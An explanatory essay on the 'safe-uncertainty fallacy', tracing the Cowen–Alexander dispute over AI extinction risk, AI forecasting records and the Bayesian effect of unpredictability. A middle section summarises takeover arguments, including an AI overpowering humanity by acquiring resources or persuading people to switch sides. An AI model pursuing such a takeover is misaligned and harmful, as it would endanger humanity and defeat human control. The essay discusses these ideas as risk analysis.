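# The safe-uncertainty fallacy: inferring that AI will be fine because nobody can predict it

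## Tyler Cowen's argument and Scott Alexander's name for it

The safe-uncertainty fallacy is an error in reasoning about the future. It runs:

> Nobody can predict how this will turn out.
>
> So it will turn out fine.

The blogger Scott Alexander named the safe-uncertainty fallacy in March 2023, in a dispute with the economist Tyler Cowen over whether advanced artificial intelligence might destroy humanity. Alexander thought Cowen had inferred that AI will be fine because nobody can predict it. Cowen denied this. Deciding who was right takes care, because people who reason this way seldom state the premise and the conclusion together.

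The mistake is easy to see in an example that doesn't involve AI. A family out walking finds a mushroom that none of them can identify. Nobody would treat their ignorance as a reason to eat it, since it could be deadly or harmless. To conclude that it will be fine, they would need to know something more, such as that hardly any mushrooms in those woods are poisonous, and their confidence would then come entirely from that knowledge.

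### Some terms

A *credence* is how strongly a person believes something, expressed as a number from 0 to 1 or a percentage. A walker with a credence of 0.2 that the mushroom is poisonous thinks it is four times as likely to be harmless. A *prior* is the credence a person has before considering a particular piece of evidence or argument. It often comes from a *base rate*, which is how often something has happened in comparable past cases. If 3 of the last 100 unknown mushrooms from those woods were poisonous, 3% is a sensible prior, and a foul smell might then raise the walker's credence. Much of the disagreement about AI is over which past cases, if any, are comparable.

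*Deep uncertainty* is when people cannot agree on the probabilities of the possible outcomes, or even on what those outcomes are. A fair die doesn't involve deep uncertainty, because everyone agrees on the six outcomes and the odds of each. Economists have an older, closely related term, Knightian uncertainty, named after Frank Knight, who in 1921 distinguished risks that people can measure from those they cannot. Cowen later appealed to Knightian uncertainty in his own defence.

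An *existential catastrophe*, finally, means human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. "Existential risk" is the chance of one.

### Cowen's post

Cowen teaches at George Mason University and co-writes the economics blog Marginal Revolution. In late March 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, he published a post there titled *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history*. He wrote that for his whole life, most Americans had been living in a bubble "outside of history" without noticing it. Their country dominated much of the world and kept them fairly safe, and no truly radical technology disrupted their lives. He thought AI was about to end the technological calm and that American dominance looked shaky too, given Ukraine and Taiwan. He believed hardly anyone was ready for these changes, and nearly all the reactions to AI that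 he saw, cheerful or gloomy, struck him as ways of coping.

Cowen's main comparison was the printing press, which made the scientific and industrial revolutions possible but also spread the writings of Lenin, Hitler and Mao. He was willing to count Europe's wars of religion among its harms too. He thought anyone replaying history would still choose the press, and he expected AI to do considerably more good than harm, though the harm would be large in absolute terms. But nobody at the start of printing, the fossil fuel era or the use of fire had any real idea what would follow. He argued that people can make only rough, short-term forecasts about technologies of this size. He applied this limit to Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for most of two decades that AI is likely to kill everyone.

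Cowen advised against arguing step by step with predictions of high existential risk. He recommended "radical agnosticism", meaning treating every specific scenario as pretty unlikely. He added that he favoured constructive work on alignment, which is making AI systems do what people intend, and that he had funded some of it through his grant programme, Emergent Ventures.

Cowen then argued that people who reason about the future from a blank slate grow more pessimistic the longer they reason, whatever the real odds. He reasoned that destruction is easier than creation and also much easier to describe. The word "boom" is enough to describe it, whereas nobody can spell out how the economy, family life and government would fit together again after a great upheaval. Cowen called the result an illusion of predictability. His cure was to let one's inner Hayekian or Popperian take over. The economist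 Friedrich Hayek held that no single mind can gather the knowledge a society runs on, and the philosopher Karl Popper held that nobody can predict the course of history because nobody can predict future discoveries. Cowen concluded that existential risk from AI was "a distant possibility", like every other future one might imagine, and should not impress anybody very much.

If Cowen is right about this bias, someone who has reached a credence by long argument has reason to lower it, just as someone whose bathroom scale reads heavy should subtract something from the reading. But Cowen did not estimate the size of the bias, so the correction might lower a credence of 33% to 25% or to 0.1%.

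Cowen anticipated the objection that you wouldn't board a plane if you were radically uncertain whether it could land. He answered that staying on the ground was not an option, because the old stability was ending anyway. The remaining question was whether people would gain anything from the change, and he thought that with AI they would. Intelligence would become more freely available, it might help against other existential risks, and the United States would keep its lead a little longer. Waiting would mean getting a Chinese version of the alignment problem, and he saw no prospect of international cooperation. "So we should take the plunge", he wrote, adding that we already had.

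### Alexander's reply

Alexander responded within days with *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. He wrote out the inference: the situation is completely uncertain, we have literally no idea how it could go, "Therefore, it'll be fine." He said the conclusion does not follow. For years, he had seen people reason the same way about when powerful AI would arrive. Because nobody knew the date, they assumed it was far off, and then progress was faster than most people expected.

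Alexander objected most sharply to Cowen's phrase "distant possibility". He asked whether Cowen meant 33%, 1%, or something between 5 and 10%, where one survey put the median AI researcher. He suspected that Cowen had no figure in mind, and that the phrase let him appear to admit the danger, and so avoid seeming arrogant, while still telling people not to worry. Cowen never had to check whether any single number would justify both. The complaint is fair, because a 1% chance would ordinarily be called distant, yet few people would board a plane with a 1% chance of crashing.

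Alexander put the chance that AI would cause human extinction at 33%. He acknowledged that this left about a two-in-three chance that it wouldn't, in which case Cowen would get to tease him. But that outcome would not make Cowen's argument sound, just as surviving the mushroom would not show that the family had reasoned well.

Alexander would normally have restated his opponent's argument in its strongest form, but he could not work out what that was in Cowen's case. He offered three guesses at the missing premise: that the base rate of things killing humanity is very low and only a strong argument could shift it, that extinction is only one of many possible futures, or that a danger nobody can prove should be treated as zero. He thought all three failed, and his rebuttals relied heavily on the example of an alien starship approaching Earth. He also mocked Cowen's closing praise of America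 as a society built for taking plunges. In Alexander's view, America had built itself to stifle innovation, and AI was finally a problem that required doing so.

### Whether the label fits

Cowen replied on 30 March, in the second item of *Thursday assorted links* on Marginal Revolution. He said he was a big fan of Alexander but called the post "a gross misrepresentation" of his argument. He said Alexander had ignored his critical point, that all this was happening anyway, along with China, historical reasoning, Hayek, Knightian uncertainty, and the idea that nobody can do more for safety until they have seen more of the progress. Cowen also criticized the AI worriers as a group for the narrow range of arguments they could handle. An open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development had just appeared, and he asked where the clergy, politicians and historians were among its signers.

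Cowen has a reasonable complaint about what Alexander left out. Alexander quoted the paragraph about distant possibilities and went straight on to "So we should take the plunge". In Cowen's post, five paragraphs separate the two, covering the end of stasis, the benefits, and China. Anyone who read only Alexander would think Cowen had argued directly from ignorance to full speed ahead. Cowen reached that conclusion by comparing upheaval that brings benefits with upheaval that brings none. That comparison may be mistaken, but it is not the safe-uncertainty fallacy. Alexander also left out Cowen's sentence supporting alignment research, which someone convinced that everything will be fine would have little reason to fund.

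Alexander's label is about right, however, for a smaller conclusion in Cowen's post, that people should stop treating existential risk from AI as a major concern. Cowen's reasons were that nobody can foresee the future, that every scenario is distant, and that long reflection makes people gloomy. His points about China and the end of stasis don't bear on this conclusion. If AI is coming regardless, a 30% chance of extinction may be unavoidable, but that doesn't make it any lower.

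Knightian uncertainty does not justify Cowen's position either. It would explain why he gave no number, but "distant" implies that the chance is small, and someone who really cannot assign a probability has no basis for saying that. He also expected the good to considerably outweigh the bad, which is a long-range forecast of the kind he had said nobody could make. He seems to have based it on the history of printing and fire, frightening technologies that worked out well. That history is at least a reason, and a critic can argue about whether it applies.

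"Safe uncertainty fallacy" is a good name for the argument in one paragraph of Cowen's post but a poor description of the post as a whole. Alexander wrote a rejoinder and linked to Cowen's post in *Open Thread 270* on Astral Codex Ten, because by then the argument was partly about whether he had understood it.

### How others took it

Many other bloggers joined the exchange. Further or Alternatively's *AI risks* (2023), posted the same day, 30 March, describes Noah Smith as broadly on Cowen's side and Zvi Mowshowitz as disagreeing at great length. The blogger was not worried about AI either, but for a different reason. The post distinguishes things that are dangerous left to themselves, like hippos and asteroids, from things that are dangerous only when people use them badly, like knives and grand pianos. It puts computers in the second group because they had improved enormously without ever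 resisting being switched off. The behaviour of later machines could refute that argument, whereas no observation could refute reassurance that rests on nobody knowing anything.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, then writing about alignment on his blog For Our Posterity, disputed Cowen's premise. He wrote that Cowen had also been wrong to call recent AI progress unpredictable, because the people building the systems had predicted it correctly, and those people were worried about controlling them. This is evidence against the claim that nobody can predict anything about AI. It is weaker evidence that the same people can predict a catastrophe, which is harder to forecast than the next model's abilities.

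The philosopher Justin Weinberg discussed the post in *Thinking about Life with AI* at Daily Nous. He pointed out that it is itself "a bold prediction" to say that AI's effects will be as unpredictable as those of fire or the printing press. Even if that prediction is right, he added, a lack of certainty does not make speculation random or pointless.

In May 2023 the online magazine The Free Press reprinted Cowen's post, and its editor introduced it as the best essay on the subject so far. The editor took its argument to be that nobody can stop this technology, so the question is how to harness it. The editor professed not to know whether Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer who had just left Google and was voicing fears about AI, would turn out to be right. So even this sympathetic reader did not take the post as a promise that AI would be safe.

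### What Cowen has said since

In *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk*, published in May, Cowen (2023) shared the podcast's summary of his position, which was that people worried about AI needed a more convincing case and were too willing to empower the state over a risk that was far from certain. In a Bloomberg column that November, Cowen (2023) wrote that when he asked AI pessimists whether they had adjusted their investments to match their beliefs, they almost always said no, which he attributed to good sense. He added that the best of them were working to make AI safer, and that this work should be encouraged.

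By late 2025 Cowen was relying on evidence of this sort more than on unpredictability. On his podcast, Conversations with Tyler (2025), a listener wrote that it was depressing to watch him and people like Mowshowitz talk past each other. Cowen replied that it should be depressing. He said the worriers should build up a peer-reviewed literature, as climate scientists had, and that he had offered to referee papers for free but nobody had yet accepted. He added that market prices did not support the worriers' view, that for the most part superforecasters (people with unusually good records in forecasting contests) did not either, and that the burden of proof was on the worriers.

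This argument differs from the 2023 one and is hard to reconcile with it. If no one can foresee these futures, then neither can traders and superforecasters, so their calm is not evidence either way. But if their calm does count as evidence, then some forecasting is possible, and Alexander can again ask for a number.

One problem with the market argument is that a person can consistently expect AI to be hugely profitable up to the day it becomes a disaster. Cowen was still challenging worriers to make investable predictions in September 2026, when Yglesias (2026) replied in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I* that the investment advice he had received from people concerned with AI safety was mostly bullish. One example was "Buy Nvidia", which had paid off well.

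In February 2026, on The Long Game's *AI With a Western Soul (with Tyler Cowen)*, Cowen predicted that AI would not make the world very different within five years but would within ten to fifteen. He also put the chance that China turns its back on AI at 10%. These forecasts need not contradict his radical agnosticism, because one can predict how large a change will be without knowing whether it will be good. But the 10% figure shows that he is willing to put a probability on a one-off historical event, which Alexander had asked him to do for extinction.

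Cowen has not changed his view that AI cannot be stopped. In March 2026 The Free Press ran his essay "How to Lose the AI Arms Race" with a subheading saying, in effect, that the government might be tempted to slow AI development but America's enemies would not. In August he answered "Not much" to a friend's question about what could stop or significantly slow the advance of AI.

His tone about the outcome has shifted more. In *Human Life in a Post-AGI World*, a talk at Google DeepMind in July, Cowen (2026) said that people should be broadly agnostic about any change this big, and that "if you're agnostic, you ought to be worried." He added that things felt pretty good at present but could always get worse, and that nobody should assume all would go well. He was speaking of institutions, careers and politics, did not mention extinction at that point, and still thought strong AI likely to be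 good on net. But his reasoning reverses the safe-uncertainty fallacy, because he treated not knowing the outcome as a reason for concern.

### The term in later use

Readers who had been baffled to see Cowen treat uncertainty as evidence against risk were glad to have a name for the argument, and the name stuck. Some of the people who now use it agree with Cowen that the future is very hard to predict, and use the name to make clear that they don't think this justifies doing nothing. One contributor to an online discussion thought prediction was getting harder and doubted that anyone could be confident of doom, but believed that even a 1% chance of it called for action. The same person had been hearing the fallacy from climate sceptics for many years and found it infuriating that such a bad argument could sound so sensible.

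The mathematician Timothy Gowers reasons in the same way, though he does not use the term. In 2026 Jacob Tsimerman invited him to join the scientific advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety. Tsimerman had announced, on receiving a Fields Medal, that he was leaving mathematical research to work on AI safety. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) explained that he accepted even though he was no expert and did not share Tsimerman's degree of alarm. He did not know how worried he ought to be, and because the stakes were so high, he wanted as many people as possible to be thinking about the problem.

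## What is said to be unpredictable: the date, the path or the outcome

People who say that nobody can predict AI may mean that nobody knows when very capable AI will arrive, by what steps it will change the world, or whether the result will be good or bad. Each of these claims can be true while the others are false. Seismologists cannot say when the next great earthquake will hit San Francisco, but they are confident that one will come, and they know which kinds of building it will damage most. A novice watching a chess grandmaster play another novice cannot guess the next move but can guess who will win. Before a close election, people know the date and the steps from nomination to count, but not the winner.

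An existential catastrophe is an outcome, so anyone who dismisses the possibility because AI is unpredictable has to claim that the outcome of AI development is unpredictable. But much of the evidence that AI is unpredictable is about when developments will happen.

### Not knowing when

In the version of the fallacy that Alexander had been hearing for years, people infer "not soon" from "nobody knows when." He answered on Astral Codex Ten that when you have no idea when something will happen, it sometimes happens soon. "Not soon" is quite a strong claim about the date, and someone who knows nothing about the date can't justify it.

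Yudkowsky (2017), in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, had criticized the same habit. He was answering people who wanted to put off safety work until artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, was visibly close. A fire alarm lets everybody leave a building at once without looking foolish. Yudkowsky thought no event would ever let people respond to AGI that way, because every sign of its approach would be open to argument.

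He took his historical examples from physics and aviation. In a 1933 speech, Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, called the idea of getting useful power from atoms "moonshine". The physicist Leo Szilard read a newspaper report of the speech and soon afterwards thought of the nuclear chain reaction, which later made both reactors and bombs possible. Even in 1939, Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he supervised the first one. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, but they flew in 1903.

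Yudkowsky's explanation is that experts judge how far off a technology is by how hard the work feels with their current tools. Physicists in 1933 split atoms by bombarding them with particles, which was so laborious that getting power from atoms seemed absurd to them. But later researchers have better tools. The date also depends on what the best-informed people in the field know, which is more than almost everybody else knows.

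Yudkowsky once asked a conference panel of eminent AI researchers to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. Most of them had just agreed that AGI was very far off. After a silence, two of them answered. One said a robot would not be able to put away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking them. The other said no system would score 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, which test whether a computer can work out what a pronoun refers to. The best score then was between 50 and 60%, and within a few months a new result had reached 70%. Neither prediction had failed by then, but Yudkowsky thought people who could say so little about the next two years had no basis for saying what would be impossible in ten.

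He also cited a survey of 352 researchers who gave very different dates for what sounds like nearly the same event. They gave even odds that machines would be able to do every occupation within 121 years, but a random subset who were asked about every task instead said 44 years. A commenter replied that the first group had already given dates for several individual occupations, and may have chosen a later date for all occupations to stay consistent with those answers. That would explain the gap, but it wouldn't make 121 years a better estimate.

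Yudkowsky's examples show that a breakthrough can feel as remote to an expert when it is two years away as when it is fifty, so experts can't reliably tell from that feeling how far away it is. The examples don't show that AGI was close in 2017, because he chose cases in which the experts were wrong, and he granted that people who say "fifty years" are sometimes right.

Another commenter modelled this with a twenty-sided die that is rolled until it shows a 1. This takes 20 rolls on average, and even just before the 1 appears, you would still expect to need 20 more. If each roll stands for a year, the chance of a 1 in the next five years is about 23%, and it is still about 23% after 50 years without a 1. People in that world would be right that nobody knows when the 1 will come, but wrong to conclude that it is safely far off.

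### How the forecasts have scored

Research gives more warning than a die does, and several groups have checked how much forecasters use that warning. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. According to the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the tournament brought together specialists in the relevant risks and superforecasters, two groups with different claims to know about humanity's future. The 169 participants answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The organizers wanted to know whether people with opposing views could persuade one another, and whether superforecasters, who forecast the near future well, had distinctive views about the far future.

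The answers to 38 of the questions were known by 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that participants had assigned to the eventual AI results on four tests. These were MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions in dozens of academic subjects), QuALITY (questions about long passages) and the International Mathematical Olympiad (a yearly contest for the best school-age mathematicians).

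| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| AI's score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| AI's score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If the four results had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply odds of about 3 in 100,000 that all of them would happen. But the same run of progress produced all four, so this is closer to one large mistake than to four. The superforecasters made the worse mistake, despite having the best general forecasting records.

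The participants also overestimated progress in some technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram or less by 2024, but it cost $7.50. The superforecasters' median forecast for carbon dioxide captured directly from the air was 32 times too high, and the experts' was 60 times too high. Over all 38 questions, individual forecasters did no better than they would have by predicting no change or by extending the current trend.

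Many people took the olympiad result as a sign that AI was good at puzzles. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) points out that olympiad problems have known answers, and that the result did not necessarily mean AI would contribute much to research. In late 2023, AI researchers expected AI to need 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each with a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute (VentureBeat, *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*). A year later, the median date given by more than 1,000 researchers was about 2054, according to Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026).

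In August and September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute put a similar question to its new standing panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports the experts' median estimate of the chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to solve one, as 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Forecasters who gave low figures pointed out that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years, and many thought AI would need an entirely new design. One quoted the president of the Clay Institute, who had said in June 2025 that AI was "very far away" from saying anything serious about the problems. Those who gave high figures often cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who had said in January 2025 that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one, within a year or a year and a half.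 It later emerged that he meant the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow.

In September 2026, a year after the survey closed, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. Hassabis was wrong about which company would do it, but he named the right problem and his timing was off by only a few months.

The panel deserves some allowance because the question depended partly on the prize rules. The Clay Institute waits at least two years after publication before it recognizes a solution, so it cannot recognize OpenAI's before late 2028. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland, a superforecaster and co-author of the LEAP work, explained that this rule let him put the chance for 2027 at 2% almost regardless of how good AI became. He gave 40% for 2030,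 twice the panel's figure, mainly because of what Hassabis had said. The prize rules do not excuse the researchers who answered "2054".

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released results on 372 open problems, out of about 4,000 that it had given its model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% of the 372 were full solutions and that the proofs covered 90 of the 500 most important open problems on an AI-made list. Tim Santens, one of the mathematicians in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), wrote that he had thought one of these results "complete science fiction". On 20 November Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with the company's internal models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, which *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) calls arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics. Two weeks before the October release, Auffinger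 (2026) had written in *Open problems, open mathematics*, a guest post on Terence Tao's blog, that none of his colleagues could predict where they would be in two years, or even three months. He was right, and both the October results and the Riemann proof came within those three months.

Todd scored forecasts from the previous eighteen months, including his own. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, and AI experts had underestimated it less. In August 2025 he had expected AI to score 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematical questions. It reached 94% that September. The heads of AI companies had slightly overestimated progress, and what they promised in six months tended to take six to eighteen.

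Even forecasters known for early dates have had to revise them. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, responded to an estimate that AI was already making AI research at Anthropic about 1.7 times as fast. Three months earlier, using the most aggressive of their forecasting models, they had put the chance of that happening by November at less than 4%. They now expect an AI that a company would choose over its entire human research staff to arrive during 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows things down. The 1.7 is uncertain, since it comes from an estimate by the evaluation group METR, which thought the total speed-up from all causes might be anywhere between 1.3 and 3.

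### Forecasts that came true late or not at all

AI sometimes arrives later than predicted. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of the field, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In April 2019 Elon Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. In the last quarter of 2024, driverless cars provided about 0.27% of ride-hailing trips in the United States, an estimate based entirely on the fleet of another company, Waymo.

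AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks eleven prominent predictions. By September 2026 it had settled five, and only the one about olympiad gold had come true. The four failures included Hinton's prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021 and Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The site picks the loudest predictions, which are likely to be worse than most. It also counts anything late as a miss, so a company head whose six-month promise takes a year scores zero there but does quite well with Todd.

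Forecasters have lately underestimated what AI can do at a keyboard, and have often expected it to change roads and hospitals sooner than it did. Mayland argues that AI gains abilities faster than they are put to use, because a driverless car company, for example, has to build vehicles and win over regulators one city at a time. He expected driverless cars to have 2.2% of American ride-hailing by 2027, while the experts expected 7.3%. Todd found something similar in the economy, where most forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on output and employment so far.

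The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's forecasts for AGI from April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would exist before 2100. Assuming it would, their median year was 2050, with a 25% chance of arrival before 2039. Multiplying 80% by 25% gives roughly a one-in-five chance of AGI before 2039. The superforecasters' median year was 2047.

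The survey question behind these figures was when most of the panel would *agree* that AGI exists, which could be later than when it arrives. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, titotal objected to another LEAP question that also asked what the panel would agree on, and thought many respondents had answered as if it asked what would happen. The institute changed the wording in its report but said the main findings stood. The panel also answered before the autumn's results in mathematics. Even with these fairly late dates, uncertainty about the timing leaves a sizeable chance that AGI will arrive soon.

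### Predicting the end without the route

The outcome could still be predictable even if all of this is true. Yudkowsky argued this in a 2008 essay, *Belief in Intelligence*. If he watched Garry Kasparov play a weaker grandmaster, he wrote, he could not predict Kasparov's moves, because he would have to be as good at chess as Kasparov to do so. But he could predict that Kasparov would win, because he knew Kasparov's aim and skill.

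Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, based their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) on this idea. They separate hard predictions from easy ones. For example, it is easy to predict that an ice cube will melt within an hour in hot water, but impossible to predict where each of its molecules will end up. They do not claim to know when someone will build a superintelligence, an AI far better than people at almost everything, or how it would overpower humanity. They describe one takeover in detail as an illustration. They think the outcome is easy to predict, and expect that everybody would die.

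They agree that nobody can foresee how it would happen, so pointing this out does not answer them. A critic has to dispute their forecast of the outcome. The chess comparison supports that forecast less than it seems to, because the rules of chess define what a player is aiming for, while what a superintelligence would aim for is the main point in dispute. The same 2008 essay also gives an example with a good outcome, in which a passenger cannot predict a driver's turns but expects to reach the airport. By Yudkowsky's reasoning, if developers managed to build a superintelligence that wanted people to flourish, we could predict that people would flourish, even though nobody could foresee how.

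So the chess analogy supports the claim that a sufficiently capable AI would get what it wanted, but not the further claim that what it wanted would be fatal to people. Yudkowsky and Soares argue for that claim separately. They say that developers grow AI systems through training and do not design them piece by piece, so they cannot choose exactly what the systems end up wanting, and that very few of the things such a system might want would allow people to survive.

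Chess players also start with equal forces. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal tested how much this matters by playing Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human, with its queen removed. titotal lost only one game in ten. Greater skill therefore does not guarantee a win if the other side starts with enough of an advantage, and humanity would start with nearly everything, including the power stations, factories and armies.

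That is a fair point against anyone who thinks "smarter" means "certain to win". It is not much comfort, though, because the rules of chess forbid most of what a clever opponent could otherwise do about a bad start, such as earning money to buy more resources or persuading opponents to change sides. A winner may also have serious weaknesses. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* points out that the program mistakes an advantage in pieces for a win in certain drawn positions, yet still easily beats any human, and infers that an AI could defeat humanity without surpassing people at every task.

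### Optimists do it too

Optimistic forecasts can also predict an outcome without predicting the path to it. American income per person has grown by roughly 2% a year since the late nineteenth century, though in no decade could anybody have listed the inventions that would produce the next decade's growth. An economist who expects people to be richer in 2060 is making an easy call of the kind Yudkowsky and Soares describe, and nobody thinks the forecast foolish merely because the economist can't name the industries. The economist relies on a long record, while Yudkowsky and Soares rely on an argument about how training works. One may well prefer the record, but that is a judgement about the quality of the evidence. Being unable to predict the path is an equally weak objection to both forecasts.

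Cowen's forecast that the good from AI will considerably outweigh the bad is a long-range one, so it fits poorly with his radical agnosticism. The two may be compatible if his agnosticism is about paths rather than outcomes. On Marginal Revolution he called "specific scenarios" unlikely, and a person can find every particular path improbable and still expect a good outcome. But many paths could also lead to extinction, so on this reading the improbability of each path is no more evidence against extinction than against prosperity.

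Cowen made an exception for short-term forecasts, which he thought people could manage imperfectly. Yudkowsky's 2017 essay argues nearly the opposite, that people can rarely predict the timing of a breakthrough more than a year or two ahead but can sometimes say something useful about its consequences, whenever it comes. The events of 2026 cast doubt on Cowen's confidence in short-term forecasts. They don't show that Yudkowsky was right about consequences, because someone could forecast mathematics benchmarks well and the fate of humanity badly, or the reverse.

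The 2022 tournament is the closest thing to a test of whether people who forecast dates well also forecast outcomes well. Its superforecasters put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38% and its experts put it at 3%, according to Longterm Wiki's *XPT (Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament)*. The Forecasting Research Institute found no link among individual participants between accuracy on the short-run questions and worry about the long run, so the superforecasters' larger errors on AI's progress don't show that the experts were closer to the truth about extinction. The accuracy scores combine questions about AI with questions about hydrogen prices and nuclear weapons, so the analysis could have missed a link specific to AI. For now, a good record on dates gives little reason to trust anyone's view of the outcome, whether reassuring or alarming.

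Dates also affect the outcome, because fast progress leaves people less time to adapt. In May and June 2026, the LEAP panel estimated the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe this century, defined as one that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the experts' median as 2% if progress is slow up to 2030, with AI no more than a capable assistant, and 10% if progress is rapid enough for AI to match or surpass the best humans by then. Anyone who accepts those figures and became convinced by the events of autumn 2026 that progress will be rapid should think a catastrophe more likely than they did in the spring, even if they have learned nothing new about the goals AI systems will have.

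## What unpredictability does to a probability

Suppose someone puts the chance that advanced AI will end in catastrophe at 10%, then learns that experts cannot predict the outcome. Whether they should raise the figure, lower it or leave it alone depends on how often experts would fail to predict a bad outcome compared with a good one.

### Unpredictability as evidence

Let U be the claim that experts cannot predict the outcome. Suppose AI causes a catastrophe in 100 of 1,000 possible worlds, which matches the credence of 10%, and that U is true in 90% of the bad worlds and 90% of the good ones. Learning U then eliminates the 10 bad worlds and 90 good ones where experts could predict the outcome. That leaves 90 bad worlds out of 900, so the credence stays at exactly 10%.

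Now suppose U is true in 90% of the bad worlds but only 60% of the good ones. Learning U leaves 90 bad worlds and 540 good ones, so the credence rises from 10% to 90 in 630, or about 14%. If the two percentages are swapped, 60 bad worlds and 810 good ones remain, and the credence falls to about 7%.

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a credence in the light of evidence, gives the same results without the counting:

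> odds of a bad outcome after learning U = odds before × P(U if bad) ÷ P(U if good)

A credence of 10% means odds of 1 to 9. In the second case, the ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.6 = 1.5, so the new odds are 1.5 to 9, or about 14%. If U is equally likely either way, the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change, however little the experts can predict.

So anyone who finds U reassuring has to believe that experts fail to predict good outcomes more often than bad ones. To lower the probability of catastrophe from 10% to 1%, U must be eleven times as likely in the good worlds as in the bad ones. Even if experts could never predict a good outcome, they would have to predict about 91% of catastrophes. Someone might believe that, perhaps because they expect an AI capable of killing everybody to first give signs that no expert could miss, but this claim about how catastrophes happen needs its own evidence.

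Cowen's view of history doesn't support the claim that AI would be harder to predict if it were going to turn out well. If nobody can foresee where a technology of this size will lead, experts would be equally unable to predict a good outcome or a bad one, so their inability is no evidence for either. Some people hold the opposite view, that unpredictability is itself a sign of danger, but that requires unpredictability to be more likely when the outcome will be bad.

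People can also easily count U twice. Most people who have a credence about AI catastrophe formed it knowing that the experts disagree. They have already taken U into account and shouldn't adjust for it again when somebody brings it up.

### Doubting an argument

Unpredictability can also matter by making people trust an argument less. Cowen's complaint about people who argue themselves into worrying is of this kind. At Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out what such distrust should do to a probability. They were writing about scientific reports that put the chance of some enormous disaster extremely low. Such a report, they pointed out, gives only the chance of disaster on the assumption that its own argument is sound. The chance that a reader wants is

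> P(bad) = P(bad if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(bad if it is not) × P(not sound)

P(bad if it is not) is the figure a person would fall back on after throwing the argument out, so call it the fallback.

Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that the report's argument has a serious flaw, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it does. Multiplying these gives one in a million, so the reader's estimate should be about a thousand times the report's, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

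One in a thousand is a reasonable estimate of the chance that a scientific argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if every journal got as much scrutiny as the best ones, and many flawed papers escape retraction. An argument can go wrong in its background theory, its model of the particular case or its calculations. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old because nobody yet knew about radioactivity, which helps keep the Earth hot. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the physics, but their model neglected lithium-7's contribution, so the yield was 15 megatons instead of the 4 to 8 they expected. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric.

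The paper's main case is particle colliders. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened at Brookhaven in New York, some people feared that it might produce "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that could convert the whole planet into more of itself. Physicists answered that cosmic rays cause similar collisions all over the universe without destroying the stars. One influential analysis used this argument to put the risk below 2 in a billion per year of operation. The analysis had about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error was about 0.3%, more than a million times the estimated risk.

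The safety case did have a gap. In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. Even if such disasters destroyed most planets, anybody able to consider the question would be living on one that had survived. They corrected for this and put the risk at less than one in a trillion per year, lower than the earlier bound. A flaw in an argument for safety doesn't prove danger, because a flawed argument can still have a true conclusion.

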